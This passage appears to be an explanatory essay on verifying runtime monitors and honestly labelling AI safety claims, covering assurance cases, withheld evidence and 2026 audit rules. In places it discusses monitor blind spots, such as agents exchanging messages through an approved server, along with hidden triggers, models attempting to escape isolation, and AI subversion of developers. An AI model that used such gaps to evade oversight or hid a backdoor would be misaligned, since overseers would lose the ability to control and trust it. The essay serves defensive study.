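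Sometimes the switch never activates the backup. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 lost two of its four engines because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. According to Rushby, two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one that appeared healthier was in charge. It calculated the right commands, but a fault kept it from sending them. The backup systems didn't start because the computers hadn't reported that both had failed. Checking the computers against their detailed requirements wouldn't have revealed the problem, because those requirements were wrong. Rushby suggests monitoring something closer to the system's purpose, such as whether the pumps run at least once an hour. The deadline makes this requirement a safety property, as it did for the agent's answers.

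Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose the same arrangement for vehicles and robots that contain large general-purpose models. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments of its own. They also recommend that each learned component come with a written list of the conditions it needs, such as sensor quality, and report "unknown" when those conditions are not met instead of passing on a doubtful answer.

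The coding agent's company could use its permission check as the switch and "end the task and alert a person" as the fallback. This works well in the sandbox, where stopping rarely hurts anyone. But the fallback is unsafe when the agent is halfway through moving a customer's database, because stopping there could lose data. The agent should therefore begin the move only if the company has a tested way to reverse it.

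### Bugs in the monitor

All of these arrangements depend on the monitor matching its specification. Engineers at NASA write monitors for experimental drones and rovers in a language called Copilot, which a compiler translates into C. An error in the translation could turn a correct specification into a faulty monitor. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, extended Copilot with proofs that a monitor matches its specification, like the proof for Khan's monitor.

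One way to rule this out is to prove the whole compiler correct, but such projects have usually taken several people several years. Scott and colleagues instead spent just under a year building CopilotVerifier, which checks each translation separately. It tries to prove that the specification and the C program produce equivalent outputs from equivalent inputs, and that the C program can't crash, or crashes only where the specification does.

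One example is a thermostat monitor that averages the last five temperature readings and turns the heating on below 18 degrees and off above 21. The specification describes endless streams of readings, but the C program stores only five numbers and overwrites the oldest each time. CopilotVerifier proves that the two match at the start and that if they match at one step, they also match at the next. Together, these proofs show that they match at every step, which testing can't show because no test can run forever.

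When Scott and colleagues ran the tool on Copilot's own test examples, they found three kinds of defect in Copilot:

- generated code that used memory unsafely;
- C code that was simply incorrect;
- operations that meant one thing in Copilot and another in C.

One mismatch was in the function that gives the sign of a number. The specification defined the sign of zero as 0, but the generated C code returned 1. A monitor that used this function to decide which side of the centre line an aircraft was on would have reported a centred aircraft as being on one side. Copilot's developers have fixed all the reported defects.

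CopilotVerifier also checks for operations that C leaves undefined. Adding 42 to a signed 32-bit integer is defined only if the integer is at most 2,147,483,605, because a larger one would overflow. (The paper prints a limit ten higher, which would be right for adding 32.) If the integer is a temperature reading, few testers would try a value that large, but a broken sensor might produce one.

Scott and colleagues distinguish verifying a monitor, or showing that its code matches the specification, from validating it, or showing that the specification is the one people wanted. CopilotVerifier only verifies. If someone had typed 81 instead of 18 in the thermostat's specification, the tool would have proved that the C program turns the heating on below 81 degrees. Similarly, a verified traffic monitor whose approved list includes the package server will follow its specification and raise no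 alarm while agents use that server to exchange messages.

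## How should claims that cannot be checked be reported?

Suppose the company behind the coding agent builds a dashboard with a row for each requirement, and all nine rows show a green "pass". Requirement 2 (every request eventually gets an answer) is green because the dashboard shows "pass" unless the monitor has reported a violation. The monitor can only return "inconclusive" for this requirement, so the row would stay green even if the agent never answered a request. Requirement 8 (the grader never saw the agent's chain of thought during training) is green because a monitor searches the finished agent's logs for grader inputs, and those logs never contain any.

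The company can find such rows by asking what event would turn each one red, because a green status is uninformative if nobody can name such an event.

### Five statuses in place of "pass"

The company could use five statuses instead, each with a sentence that gives its scope.

| Status | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Proved under stated assumptions | "In version 3.2, text from a fetched web page can't determine who receives a message, assuming that the model can only return text and that our list of untrusted sources is complete." |
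| No violation observed in *n* runs | "In 400,000 tasks last year, our monitor found no outside message after the agent had read a secret file. It covers email, code pushes and web requests." |
| Reviewed by named people on a stated version | "Jane Holt and Omar Said read version 41 of the sandbox's network settings on 3 November and found no route to the internet. They didn't examine the package server." |
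| Asserted by the developer | "The company says that no grader received the chain of thought during training. Nobody outside the company has seen the grader inputs." |
| Not checkable at present | "No known method can show that the agent has no hidden trigger. We tried 2,000 likely triggers, and none worked." |

Requirement 8 counts as asserted because the company could let the auditor read the grader inputs. But even a fully cooperative company couldn't give her anything that rules out every hidden trigger.

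Some requirements need more than one status. Requirement 7 covers both a failure rate and a hidden trigger. For the failure rate, the company can report 400,000 tasks without a failure and the upper limit on the rate that this implies. The hidden trigger cannot be checked, so a single label for the whole requirement would mislead readers about one of the two parts.

A status can also expire. If the company replaces version 3.2 with version 3.3, somebody needs to run the analyser again, because the proof about web text covers only version 3.2. If anyone has seen the agent break a requirement, the company should report the violation.

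### The verification matrix

Systems engineers use a table called a verification matrix to plan how they will check a product such as a spacecraft. It has a row for each requirement and assigns each one to one or more of four methods:

- test, in which engineers operate the product under controlled conditions and measure the result;
- analysis, in which they use calculations or models, often for conditions they can't reproduce;
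- inspection, in which they examine the product or its documents;
- demonstration, in which they operate the product to show that it can do something, without detailed measurements.

Proofs and static analysis count as analysis, and code review counts as inspection. Demonstration is the least useful method for a learned agent. If the agent asks a customer's permission before deleting a folder in a demonstration, the customer learns that the agent can ask, but not whether it will ask next time.

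When a matrix lists only methods, a reader can mistake an unchecked claim for a checked one. If an engineer writes "inspection" beside requirement 8, for example, the reader may assume that somebody has done the inspection, although the entry only names a suitable method. Adding two columns to the matrix prevents this.

| Requirement | Method | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9. No route to the internet | inspection | signed review of settings, version 41 | reviewed |
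| 8. Grader never saw the reasoning | inspection | none | asserted |
| 7. No hidden trigger | none known | 2,000 failed attempts to find one | not checkable |

### Recording doubts in an assurance case

The matrix has little room for reasons, so it can't show how much an unchecked claim matters to the rest of the safety argument, but an assurance case can. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a version of the method in which engineers search for "defeaters", meaning reasons to doubt the case, and record their responses. This is meant to counter the tendency to look only for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached.

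*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a record of the sandbox connecting to the internet. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim that does not show it is false, such as the discovery that the traffic recorder was off for a week.

For requirement 8, the case would contain the claim that no grader received the reasoning, supported only by the company's statement. A colleague could add the defeater "an error in the scoring code may have exposed the reasoning, as happened at Anthropic and OpenAI". The company might resolve it by scanning the grader inputs. Otherwise it becomes a residual doubt that somebody has to accept before the company can rely on the case.

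*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a published safety case about cyber misuse that includes the claim "Incident monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day". The evidence for this claim has a defeater (a reason to doubt it), but the case doesn't specify whether its developers will mitigate the doubt or accept it. A case fails if it has a significant doubt that nobody can remove or mitigate. Under Assurance 2.0, the people who build each case decide which doubts are significant.

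Counting doubts doesn't settle that question. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure written $x|y$, where $y$ is the number of doubts, called defeaters, and $x$ is the number resolved. Suppose the company lists ten doubts about its sandbox and resolves nine, for a score of $9|10$. If the remaining doubt is that the package server might relay traffic to the internet, the sandbox could have the same flaw as OpenAI's despite the high score.

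### Claims from 2026 reports

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judges the overall risk from misaligned models to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company published its reasoning in a separate risk update, and outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model. But no test measures the overall risk, and outsiders can't examine most of the internal evidence that Anthropic weighed. The claim should therefore be given the status "asserted by the developer", with a note that the developer gave its reasons.

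Anthropic also claims that the model does not cross its threshold for automated research, which is compressing two years of progress into one. The model's gains were above the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributes them to factors other than AI speeding up its research. Outsiders can't check this without the company's internal research records, so it is also an assertion. Anthropic says it holds the conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model", which is useful to know, although readers can't tell how confident the company was before.

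Anthropic also believes that the risk of catastrophe from novel chemical or biological weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone. The company didn't do so, so nobody can observe what would have happened. Others could try to repeat the results of trials that measure how much the model helps people with biology, but nobody can currently check the step from those results to the probability of a catastrophe.

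A claim about isolation should be easier to check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes network barriers that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet" during training. This is close to requirement 9. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to get out. If it published the number of attempts and the results, the claim could move from "asserted" to "no violation observed in *n* runs". The earlier isolation failures at OpenAI and Anthropic are a good reason to ask for those figures.

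A precise number can still be an unverified assertion. OpenAI has proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It published its models' perplexity scores over time but computed them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Its chief scientist concedes that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories. A limit based on them would depend on each company's own measurements until someone else can repeat the calculation.

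### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a type of assurance case that safety-critical industries have historically used (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants.

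The proposal has its own way of finding defeaters. According to Bu Shuqing's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague looks for holes in the case and writes a dissent that includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If a new problem such as a security flaw might invalidate the case, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause all affected runs. Auditors should get enough access to check the case.

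One guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This restates requirement 8 as a rule for future runs. A company can adopt the rule sincerely and still break it through a programming error, so the rule is weak evidence about any finished run. For each run, OpenAI would have to report whether it scanned the grader inputs, what the scan could detect and what it found. The guidelines also recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them, which would make an outside review of those inputs more convincing.

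The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside the company or by customers. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the full list would greatly improve on current practice. But he writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that following all of it would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

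Anthropic's alignment researchers wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is "probably infeasible", but that a safety case should still be a clear and checkable argument. If a safety case is available only to the developer, only the developer's staff can check it, and everyone else has to take its conclusion on trust.

### Three ways to treat withheld evidence

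Developers often have reasons to withhold evidence. When Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's investigation of the accidental grading, OpenAI treated the scale of its training as commercially sensitive. Its staff also told the reviewer that the grader was unlikely to have penalised only rare mentions of power-seeking, a worrying scenario, but they couldn't share why.

Redwood Research's reviewer describes three ways to treat information missing from a company's published evidence. A reader can assume that the missing information would support the company's conclusion, or draw conclusions only from the evidence available. A reader can also assume that the company chose what to publish in order to persuade, which casts doubt on the published evidence too.

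An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has some fault. A faulty model would pass any one test 10% of the time, independently of its other results, and a sound model would always pass. The company publishes one passed test and mentions another that it can't share. A reader who assumes the worst ignores the second test and suspects that the company ran ten tests and published one that the model passed. A faulty model would pass at least one of ten tests with probability

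$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

so the published result would be only weak evidence.

| Treatment of the gaps | Chance of the fault in the example | Redwood's verdict on OpenAI's post |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the best | 1% | looks very reasonable |
| Ignore undefended evidence | 9% | somewhat worse, because some reassurances rest on unshared evidence |
| Assume the worst | 39% | not convincing |

The reviewer's main assessment, that the investigation removed 80% of the extra concern, is closest to the second treatment. That treatment seems a sensible default for a published assessment because it doesn't require guessing the company's motives. A regulator deciding whether to allow something irreversible may have reason to use the third.

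The company can narrow the gap without publishing its secrets. If it announces the test in advance and promises to publish the result whatever it is, the reader no longer has to suspect that it chose one of ten, and the 39% falls to 9%. Answering questions also helps. The reviewer initially struggled to evaluate OpenAI's key claims, and OpenAI then updated its post to answer the most important questions.

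### Does candour get punished?

A company might object that honest labels could lose it customers, because its dashboard would show "asserted" and "not checkable" while a competitor's showed nine green lights.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that a model in limited internal use had failed in ways "not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations". OpenAI paused access and built new tests. There is some evidence that disclosures of this kind give critics material. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT, relying on OpenAI's own admissions, including that it doesn't fully know how its product works.

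The problem is worse for faults that a company finds only by searching for them, as OpenAI did with its scan for accidental grading. A developer without a scanner has no such faults to disclose, so readers who count admitted faults can judge it more favorably than a developer that searched.

The statuses partly correct this, because the developer without a scanner can claim only "asserted", while OpenAI can give the share of attempts affected. Candour can also earn trust. Redwood Research severely criticised Anthropic's processes, but its staff also wrote that Anthropic's openness about the errors helps with trust. That may do little to reassure a company that expects lawsuits. Outside audits are a stronger answer, because a company gains less by hiding a fault that an auditor is likely to find anyway, and its competitors face the same scrutiny.

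### What the rules require in December 2026

Illinois is the first American state to require such audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires them of frontier model developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The annual audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. No developer has yet had to undergo one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have similar laws but do not require independent audits.

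The auditor must be independent and have access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier. The developer must also keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), so investigators could return to it after an accident.

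The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements for a safety framework, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it, but doesn't decide whether a model is safe. Each developer writes its own framework. Suppose one company promises that no grader will ever receive a model's reasoning, and another promises to "take care with training signals". An auditor who finds that a grader received the reasoning can report a breach by the first company, but may have no grounds to fault the second. The law could therefore move some claims from "asserted" to "reviewed" while still giving developers a reason to make vague promises.

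The Act also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report concerns, with monthly updates on the company's response. An employee may be the only person who knows that a log is incomplete, and an auditor could easily miss this. From January 2027, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. The penalties are small for a large developer, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

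The code of practice for general-purpose AI models gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. OpenAI publishes safety and security reports on its models under the EU rules. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk. The interval matters for any status tied to a version, because a developer can release several new models in six months.

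Some outside checks have begun without a legal requirement. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its work from inside the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will spend four months examining four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
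- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo can review training records for the first claim, but an incentive may be too weak to notice in them. The second and third claims can at best be reported as "no violation observed", with the number of runs and the detection method. The fourth is the hardest because nobody can measure how often a monitor misses a kind of subversion that nobody has found.

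Under Apollo's terms, its reports will list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that, so readers at least know where evidence is missing.

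Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired argue that the arrangements still make it easy for the company to hide things. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but points out that they are short, that the assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and that they get much less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The Illinois audits will check this from 2028.
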